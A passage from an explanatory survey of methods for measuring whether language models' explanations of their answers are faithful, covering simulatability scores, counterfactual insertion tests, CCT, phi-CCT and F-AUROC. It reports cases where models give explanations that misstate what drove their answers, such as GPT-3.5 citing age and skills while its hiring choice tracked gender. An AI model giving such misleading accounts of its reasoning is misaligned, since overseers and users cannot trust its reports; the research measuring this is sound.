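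GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, which probably make fewer such mistakes. But their developers don't usually publish the training data either, so a high score on an old public dataset is weak evidence about a company's own documents. The company can get better evidence by having people rate explanations of recent, unpublished text, including explanations of wrong labels.

Some newer work transfers the ability to reason rather than explanations from a similar task. In *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning* (2025), a Llama model trained to reason about mathematics, code and science generated reasons for labels in emotion classification. Training a classifier to generate reasons along with its labels raised overall accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, although performance on the class "surprise" dropped sharply. The researchers describe the reasons as often plausible but variable in quality,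 and they left human evaluation to future work. As with MNLI in Camburu and colleagues' experiments, label accuracy doesn't show whether the explanations are good.

Most of this evidence is also limited to English. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) machine-translated test examples from three datasets (e-SNLI, one for fact-checking and one for hate speech) into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, keeping the original labels. This tests the same content in each language, but translation can change whether one sentence follows from another or whether a comment is hateful. So if explanations look worse in Bengali, researchers need to check that the translated text still fits its label before they blame the model.

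## Do explanations help an observer predict the classifier?

If an explanation reveals how a classifier decides, reading it should make the classifier easier to predict. Researchers measure this as simulatability, which is how well an observer (a person or another model) can predict the classifier's output, with or without its explanation. The observer tries to predict the label that the classifier outputs, even if that label is wrong. For the classifier that outputs "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", a good observer would predict "contradiction" even if both sentences described the same sleeping man.

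A simulatability test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a rating does, because it compares the observer's predictions with the classifier's actual output. It is still an indirect test, since an explanation can help an observer predict a label without describing the process that produced it.

The observer's accuracy is also misleading on its own, because some inputs make the label obvious without an explanation and some explanations leak the label. Almost anyone would predict "negative" for a review that calls the acting terrible. An observer who reads the explanation "You can not infer they are at church" can predict "neutral" without seeing either sentence of the pair.

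### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed a score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), to deal with both problems. For each example *i*, the observer predicts the classifier's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The effect of the explanation is

*d*ᵢ = (1 if the observer is right with both, otherwise 0) − (1 if the observer is right from the input alone, otherwise 0)

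*d*ᵢ is 1 if the explanation changes the observer's prediction from wrong to right, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Subtracting the result for the input alone ensures that an explanation gets no credit when the observer could predict the classifier's output without it.

An explanation counts as leaking if the observer is right from the explanation alone. The researchers average *d*ᵢ separately over the *n*₁ leaking examples and the *n*₀ others, then take the mean of the two averages:

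LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ *d*ᵢ over the leaking examples

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ *d*ᵢ over the other examples

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 cases.

| Group | Cases | Right from input alone | Right with explanation too | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | 22.5 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 86 | 14 |

LAS is (22.5 − 20) / 2 = 1.25 percentage points. The raw gain of 14 points comes entirely from cases where the explanation gave away the label. In the other cases, the explanations made the observer less accurate.

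Because both groups count equally, each non-leaking case in this example affects the score four times as much as a leaking one. The imbalance is greater in real data. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97 percent of human explanations in e-SNLI and 85 percent in CoS-E leak the label. The SNLI test set has almost 10,000 pairs, so roughly 300 of them determine half the score for human explanations.

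A good reason for a label will usually point to that label, so leakage isn't a fault in itself. LAS doesn't fully adjust for leakage, because an explanation that only repeats the label can still correct the observer's prediction, which raises the average for the leaking group.

### Scores for people and for the four designs

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base as the observer. They trained it on the classifier's outputs and randomly removed the input or the explanation from some training examples so that it learned to predict from either one. Without this step, the observer relied too much on explanations and predicted poorly from the input alone, which would have exaggerated the benefit of the explanations.

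The table compares human explanations with those from the four designs described earlier. MT designs use one model for both tasks, and ST designs pass explanations to a second model. RA explanations, unlike RE explanations, are written for a given label. For the human explanations, the observer predicted the human label. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Source of explanations | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Observer's accuracy with input and explanation, SNLI | Same, CommonsenseQA |
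|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| MT-RE | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| MT-RA | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| ST-RE | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 93.9% | 82.2% |
| ST-RA | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 99.8% | 88.5% |

ST-RA scored about as well as people on both datasets. MT-RE did worst, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. This is expected, since MT-RE writes explanations without its predicted label as input.

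The table also shows that neither the observer's accuracy nor BLEU can replace LAS. With MT-RA's explanations, the observer predicted 92.3 percent of the CommonsenseQA answers, more than with human explanations, but MT-RA's LAS was about zero. On SNLI, MT-RE and ST-RA had similar BLEU scores, 19.5 and 20.9, but their LAS scores differed by more than 22 points.

The margins of error understate the uncertainty in the scores because they account only for the choice of test examples. Retraining the models also changes the scores. With three random seeds, MT-RE scored −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7 on SNLI, and ST-RA's score on CommonsenseQA ranged from 7.2 to 13.4. The ranking of the designs usually stayed the same, so it is more reliable than the size of any gap between them.

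LAS measures how useful explanations are to a particular observer, so the choice of observer also affects the score. When the researchers replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, the score for the same human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1, with a margin of 2.7.

### Does the T5 observer resemble a person?

Three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples. They made 1,800 predictions in all, and no one saw the same example in more than one form. Unlike T5, they had not been trained on the classifier's outputs. For all 600 examples, they compared their results with T5's on whether the explanation leaked and whether it helped.

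People and T5 agreed fairly well about leakage (rank correlation 0.53), but less about whether an explanation had helped (0.29). In 159 cases the explanation corrected T5's prediction, but in 104 of those it made no difference to the person. One question was where John found his old water hose, which was near his car. The explanation that a garage "is the only place where you can find old water hoses" helped T5 but not the person, presumably because the person had already guessed a garage from the mention of the car.

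Explanations that misled T5 often did not mislead people. In 56 of 85 such cases, the person's prediction was no better or worse with the explanation than without it. LAS therefore probably overstates how much explanations help or hurt people's predictions.

### REV and new information

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer without giving a reason for it. For example, a model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh might answer "refrigerator" and explain, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." That explanation only combines the question with the answer. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) found that LAS gives such restatements high scores, and they designed a metric that gives them low scores.

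REV measures how much an explanation adds to a restatement. One model predicts the label from the restatement *b*, and another predicts it from *b* together with the explanation *r*. For a label *y*, the score is

REV = log *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*)

If the restatement alone gives the label a probability of 0.6 and the explanation raises it to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to another label scores below 0.

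Human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, which fits the poor quality of CoS-E. On e-SNLI they averaged only 0.08. The researchers attribute this low score to e-SNLI's templates, but the restatements may also be responsible. In NLI, a restatement has to express that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. This nearly reveals the label to the model, so even an excellent explanation can add little.

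Crowdworkers judged how much new information the explanations for 230 ECQA questions provided. REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the workers, while LAS reversed two of them. This is modest support for REV because there were only four sources to rank.

REV also measures something different from LAS. Its two models are trained on gold labels and human explanations, so they never learn how the classifier behaves. A high score means that an explanation offers new support for a label, not that it helps anyone predict the classifier. REV also does not check whether the support is true. Explanations from GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google language model, had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59 percent.

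In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to test such scores. They argue that a good score should be highest for reference explanations that are tied to the label by construction, should respond appropriately to changes in an explanation's meaning, and should not depend on the classifier's accuracy. On three text classification datasets, none of the existing scores they tested met all three requirements. They attribute this to the use of pretrained models as observers, because the models' own knowledge makes it hard to tell what the explanation contributed.

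### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage is a problem because the observer predicts the label that the explanation was written to justify. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead had observers predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the observer about the model.

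GPT-4 failed in this way when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes", explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered "no". A rater could accept the explanation as sensible and factually correct without discovering this inconsistency.

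The researchers call their measure counterfactual simulatability. Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and three crowdworkers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers dropped questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. Generality measures how varied those questions are, since an explanation is more useful if it applies to many inputs.

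Workers could use their own knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, this implies that pigs, which are omnivores, can too. A model that lacked this fact about pigs might answer "no" and lose precision, even though it had followed its own explanation. Some errors may therefore come from missing knowledge.

The main test used StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. The table also shows results for a second task, choosing which of two replies to an online post people preferred. GPT-4 replaced the workers as the observer on that task.

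| Model and order | Precision, StrategyQA | Precision, preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, explanation first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, answer first | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, answer first | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Writing the explanation before the answer made no consistent difference, although the explanation can influence the answer only in that order. Precision was higher on the preference task, where the models were less accurate, so explanations aren't necessarily better guides to a model's behaviour on easier tasks.

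These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because no observer made predictions without an explanation. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered "yes" about the BLT might guess "yes" for pork belly too. The researchers did show that the content of explanations matters, because precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent when they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

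Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.02. Disagreement among the raters can't fully explain this, since their plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. However, the researchers compared only four explanations for each question, all from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A wider range of quality might have revealed a stronger relationship.

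### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. Their observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related one. It does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

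If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanations removed a third of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations lowered the observer's accuracy.

Most of the inputs are table rows that the researchers turned into text with a template. In one dataset, each input describes an employee by attributes such as age, education, salary and overtime, and the question is whether the person is likely to leave the company soon. Other datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups.

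For the six tabular datasets, the related question came from another row that differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later, which an automatic method had produced by changing one feature at a time.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset, and averaged the results over five language models acting as observers. Explanations helped for every model. The table shows a selection.

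| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

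Across all 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, scored highest. Very small models gave poor explanations of their own predictions, but beyond a modest size, increasing model size had no clear benefit.

For six Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users also helped observers more than the models' step-by-step reasoning did. The reasoning was more than five times as long on average, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

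Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most common answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Both are far above the gains of about 35 percent from the explanations.

### When every observer is wrong

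The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, so its stated principle did not determine its choice.

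That example is clearly misleading, but the percentage may overstate the problem because the definition doesn't require any observer to have been right without the explanation. Some cases may have been so hard to predict that the explanation made no difference, and in others the model's answer may have varied by chance.

Results also differed between datasets. The average normalized gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes and 6.0 percent on Moral Machines, where several small models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent there, which means observers predicted the classifier better without its explanations.

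### Do models know something that others don't?

An explanation might help an observer just by pointing out what matters in a case, even if its writer knew nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the top three models from each family and excluded observers from the explaining model's own family.

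| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But borrowed explanations achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it doesn't require knowledge of the model's internal workings.

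The observers' mistakes help account for this. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so in 12 to 20 percent. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have a similar effect, whoever wrote it.

Observers that made fewer such mistakes also gained less. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 points for the three weaker observers. Their normalized gain was also smaller, about 24 percent compared with 33 to 36 percent. Today's strongest models might gain even less.

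Mayne and colleagues interpret the small remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude's cited salary, position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and more years at the company, all five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

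GPT-5.2 could have produced the better explanation without inspecting its own workings. If it tends to treat length of service as important, that tendency could shape both its answers and its explanations of them. The other models also had little chance of matching it, because they explained only their own answers and never saw how GPT-5.2 answered other questions. A stricter test would let an outside model see many of GPT-5.2's answers before explaining one of them.

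### From table rows to ordinary text

Descriptions made from table rows are unusually easy to explain in a way that helps an observer predict the classifier. Each has a short list of features, so an explanation can name the ones that matter, and the related question changes one or two of them. A film review has no such list, and its tone may depend on irony or on the order of its points. A reason such as "the acting was terrible" may be of little help in predicting how the classifier would label a different review.

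Mayne and colleagues also tried hand-written questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The normalized gain fell from about 35 percent for both models in the main test to 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The drop may be due to BBQ's sensitive social judgments, which Moral Machines also involves, rather than the form of the text. Even so, developers would need to test on ordinary text before expecting gains of about 35 percent there.

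### When the observers are people

All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 volunteers, mostly regular users of language models. The volunteers saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

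The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of about 5 percent. With 700 questions in each condition, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Practice may have contributed, since the explanations always came in the second phase.

The same study found far larger gains when language models were the observers, but these are not comparable with the volunteers' results. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0 to 80.9 percent, mostly because it guessed in 91.9 percent of cases instead of 76.8. When it guessed, it was right 88.1 percent of the time with explanations and 86.0 percent without.

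The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a general criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, and struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. For example, GPT-4 was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered "no", mainly because Oscars have a different shape and weight and would probably be damaged. The follow-up supposed that someone had altered them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. That removes the objection about shape and weight but not the one about damage, and the explanation doesn't indicate which reason decided the answer. On follow-ups of this kind, the volunteers were right only 36 percent of the time without explanations and 40 percent with them, both worse than a coin toss.

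## Does the explanation mention what changed the prediction?

An observer can often predict a classifier's labels from an explanation that leaves out the real reason for them. A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the input so that the label changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions the change, since the new label depends at least partly on it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure, the counterfactual test, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*.

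### Inserting a word

The researchers insert one or more adjacent words into an input and keep the cases where the classifier's label changes. They then look for the inserted words in the explanation of the new label. If none appears, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one NLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair "neutral" and explains, "Not all men are tall." Adding "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changes the label to "contradiction" and the explanation to "A man is not a tall person." The new label is reasonable, because the suit is black. But the explanation leaves out the colour and cites the man's height, which had not led to "contradiction" before.

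The test needs insertions that change the label, and Atanasova and colleagues looked for them in two ways. The simpler method inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, taken from the dictionary database WordNet. The other used a T5-Base model trained to fill gaps. In training, the researchers hid one to three consecutive tokens of an input, gave the model the label the classifier had predicted, and trained it to restore the missing tokens. To generate insertions, they gave it a different label, so it tended to propose words that fit that label. Both methods tried four candidates at each of four random positions.

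### Unmentioned words in four designs

The researchers tested the four T5-Base designs described earlier. The designs use either one model for both tasks (MT) or two models (ST), and the explanations are either written for a given label (RA) or not (RE). The table gives percentages of all test examples. The last three columns show how often the search found an insertion that changed the label but did not appear in the explanation.

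| Dataset and design | Label changed, both methods | Unmentioned: random words | Unmentioned: editor | Unmentioned: both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: MT-RE | 65.0 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 34.6 |
| e-SNLI: MT-RA | 63.8 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 31.1 |
| e-SNLI: ST-RE | 61.2 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 35.6 |
| e-SNLI: ST-RA | 67.3 | 20.4 | 27.4 | 37.0 |
| CoS-E: MT-RE | 59.9 | 37.3 | 38.6 | 51.1 |
| CoS-E: MT-RA | 56.8 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 48.6 |
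| CoS-E: ST-RE | 67.5 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 59.0 |
| CoS-E: ST-RA | 63.6 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 52.0 |
| ComVE: MT-RE | 61.1 | 29.7 | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| ComVE: MT-RA | 58.1 | 25.5 | 31.4 | 42.9 |
| ComVE: ST-RE | 62.9 | 31.1 | 37.0 | 48.7 |
| ComVE: ST-RA | 61.8 | 29.1 | 39.5 | 51.9 |

With both methods combined, the search found unmentioned changes for 31 to 37 percent of e-SNLI examples, 49 to 59 percent of CoS-E examples and 43 to 52 percent of ComVE examples. (The paper's text gives 37 percent as the lowest figure, which doesn't match its own results.)

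Some of the explanations are clearly unrelated to the label. One ComVE pair is "Everyone hates paying taxes" and "Nobody hates paying taxes". The model picked the first sentence as more nonsensical and explained, "Paying taxes is a good thing." After the researchers added "ardently" before "hates" in the second sentence, the model picked that one instead but gave the same explanation.

These percentages count the examples in which at least one insertion changed the label without being mentioned in the explanation. Each method has at least 16 chances per example to find such an insertion, so the percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that a longer search would probably find more. A model that passed every time could still be unfaithful, because the search might have missed the words that would expose it.

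The editor changed labels more often than inserting random words did. On e-SNLI, though, when a random word changed the label, the explanation was more likely to leave that word out. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random words are rare in the dataset. Few of the annotators' explanations that the model is trained to imitate contain a word like "semi-formal", one of the inserted words.

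The researchers matched words automatically, so a paraphrase of an inserted word would have counted as an omission. One of the researchers checked 800 examples by hand and found no paraphrases.

The ST designs did slightly worse than the matching MT designs on every dataset, even though the explanation can influence the label only in an ST design. This may be because the second model also reads the input, so an inserted word can change the label without appearing in the explanation.

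### Feeding the explanation back in

If an explanation gives the real reason for a label, that reason alone should lead the model to the same label. The input reconstruction test, from the same paper, builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives it the same label.

Most explanations in e-SNLI follow templates, which the researchers use to turn an explanation into a new premise and hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes people talking outside a building with a sign that reads "HI-POINTE", and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model labels the pair "neutral" and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new premise is therefore "People are talking", and the new hypothesis is "They are having a chat." The model labels this new pair "entailment", so the stated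 reason does not lead to "neutral". The original label may have depended on the words about the work building, which the explanation leaves out.

For ComVE, the explanation replaces the sensible sentence. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model correctly rejected the second sentence because "Monkeys have short necks." When that explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model rejected the explanation instead.

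On e-SNLI, the researchers could rebuild an input for only 39 to 45 percent of examples, because both parts of the explanation had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. Of those examples, 17 to 24 percent failed this test and were counted as unfaithful, which is 8 to 10 percent of all examples, depending on the design. The researchers could rebuild an input for every ComVE example, and 23 to 40 percent failed. They found no rule for rebuilding CoS-E questions.

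The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. MT-RA had the fewest unmentioned changes on all three datasets, but on ComVE it failed the reconstruction test most often, in 40.3 percent of cases, while ST-RE failed least often, in 22.7 percent.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran both tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples per task, and found even larger disagreements. On ComVE, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 passed the counterfactual test in 86 percent of cases and the reconstruction test in 19 percent. GPT-2 passed the reconstruction test every time, even though it picked the nonsensical sentence only 49 percent of the time, which is about chance. A model that gives the same answer to every input will pass even if its explanations are poor.

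### What a missing word proves

An inserted word can change the label indirectly, by changing how the model uses the other words. In an example from Siegel and colleagues (2025), the text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 percent. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8 percent, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies the man is outdoors.

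Inserting "greyish" may have changed how the model interpreted the scene, so that the sweeping then led it to predict "entailment". But the man was sweeping before the insertion too, and the model's first explanation was that he might be sweeping indoors. The second explanation is therefore at best incomplete, because it omits what changed the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues also hold that an explanation should mention the inserted word even when it affects the prediction through other words. They expect such indirect effects to be rare, but they didn't test this.

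Random insertions can produce strange text. Most people would not write "a semi-formal drummer", and a model may behave differently on odd text than on ordinary text. In ComVE, an inserted word can also make both sentences sensible or both nonsensical, leaving the question with no right answer. Mayne and colleagues avoided random insertions for this reason and took their changed inputs from real data.

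Another solution is to have a language model rewrite the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use one to list the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of job candidates, and then to change one concept at a time. They measure how much each change shifts the distribution of the tested model's answers and how often its explanations imply that the concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements.

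Researchers illustrated the problem by asking GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character but never gender. The edited question is as natural as the original, so odd wording can't account for this result.

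Matching words misses synonyms, and it gives credit to an explanation that mentions a word only to dismiss it as irrelevant. It also can't detect redundant reasons. If a review already calls the acting terrible, adding "boring" may not change the label, even if the model relied on both words. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge whether an explanation cited the inserted word, but early results suggested that this would introduce its own errors.

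### Explanations that repeat everything

A model can pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since the inserted word will always be there. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They argue that a useful explanation should be more likely to mention words that affect the prediction than words that don't.

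They also object to counting only changes in the top label, because an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49 to 51 percent can count as a change, while a much larger rise from 1 to 49 percent doesn't.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) deals with both problems. It first measures how far an insertion shifts the label probabilities, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*p*(label before) − *p*(label after)|, summed over the labels

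In one pair, the text describes three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave "entailment" 0.1 percent, "neutral" 75.0 percent and "contradiction" 23.6 percent. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the text, the figures were 0.1, 4.9 and 94.4 percent. The shift is ½ × (0 + 0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which mentions the inserted word.

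The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. Because a mention is either there or not, the correlation can be written as

CCT = √(*m*(1 − *m*)) × (average shift for mentioned words − average shift for unmentioned words) / *s*

where *m* is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention and *s* is the standard deviation of all the shifts. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if mentioned words have no more effect than unmentioned ones.

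The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, with 20 examples and their human-written explanations in each prompt. They used random insertions and kept the 20% that a chat model judged most natural. The middle columns show the percentage of label changes whose cause the explanation didn't mention, so lower is better. These figures can't be compared with the T5 results above, because those are percentages of all examples.

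| Model and order | Unmentioned: e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | CCT: e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, label first | 32.5 | 30.4 | 81.3 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 7B, explanation first | 43.5 | 31.7 | 78.7 | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| 13B, label first | 39.4 | 28.6 | 82.0 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| 13B, explanation first | 45.5 | 30.2 | 78.4 | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| 70B, label first | 29.3 | 24.1 | 70.0 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
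| 70B, explanation first | 37.2 | 28.8 | 69.2 | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

The explanations on ECQA look the most faithful by the original test, but their CCT is close to zero because they are long and repeat much of the question, including inserted words that had no effect. Even the best score in the table, 0.411, means that mentions account for only about a sixth of the variation in the shifts.

Writing the explanation before the label lowered the CCT score on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE. So an explanation that can influence the label isn't necessarily more accurate about what influenced it.

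### The phi-CCT and a two-by-two example

The CCT needs the probability of each label, which companies don't always provide for their models. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which records only whether the label changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) gives an invented example in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When "secretly" is inserted, it answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation would leave "secretly" out. The paper uses the agreement between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation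 as a training signal.

Call the number of insertions that changed the label *a* if the explanation mentions them and *b* if it doesn't. For insertions that left the label unchanged, call the same two numbers *c* and *d*. Then

phi-CCT = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Suppose that researchers try 100 insertions on each of two models, and 20 of them change the label each time.

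| Model | Changed, mentioned (*a*) | Changed, unmentioned (*b*) | Unchanged, mentioned (*c*) | Unchanged, unmentioned (*d*) | Changes mentioned | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Wordy | 18 | 2 | 72 | 8 | 90% | 0 |

The wordy model does better on the original test, but its explanations include 90 percent of inserted words, whether or not those words changed the prediction. The selective model's explanations include 60 percent of the inserted words that changed the prediction and 20 percent of those that didn't.

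Across the models, datasets and prompts tested, the phi-CCT accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9 percent. Ignoring the probabilities therefore loses little information, because most random insertions barely change them, and large shifts that leave the top label unchanged are rare.

### F-AUROC

The phi-CCT also depends on how many insertions change the label, which has little to do with the explanations. Let *H* be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, *F* the share of other words that they mention, and *k* the number of insertions that changed the label divided by the number that didn't. The formula above becomes

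phi-CCT = √*k* (*H* − *F*) / √((*kH* + *F*)(*k*(1 − *H*) + 1 − *F*))

For the selective model, *H* is 0.6, *F* is 0.2 and *k* is 20/80. If only 1.4 percent of insertions had changed the label, as with Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, the selective model's phi-CCT would drop from 0.36 to 0.12, even though it would mention words just as selectively.

When changes are rare, unnecessary mentions also lower the score more than omissions do, so short explanations have an advantage. A terser model that mentions 40 percent of influential words and 5 percent of others would score 0.18 if the same 1.4 percent of predictions changed. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect when they told Qwen 2.5 72B to be either concise or comprehensive. The concise explanations scored higher on both the CCT and the phi-CCT.

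F-AUROC removes both influences. The researchers prompt a model with five length settings, which range from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and include one with no length instruction. They plot the *F* and *H* values from each setting as a point, with *F* on the horizontal axis. They then add the points (0, 0) for mentioning nothing and (1, 1) for mentioning everything, draw the tightest outward-curving boundary around the points, and measure the area beneath it.

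F-AUROC is 0.5 for a model whose mentions are unrelated to what changed the prediction, and 1 for a perfect model. If the selective model could also produce the terser explanations on request, its points would be (0.05, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6), and its F-AUROC would be 0.725. With only the second point, its F-AUROC would be 0.70.

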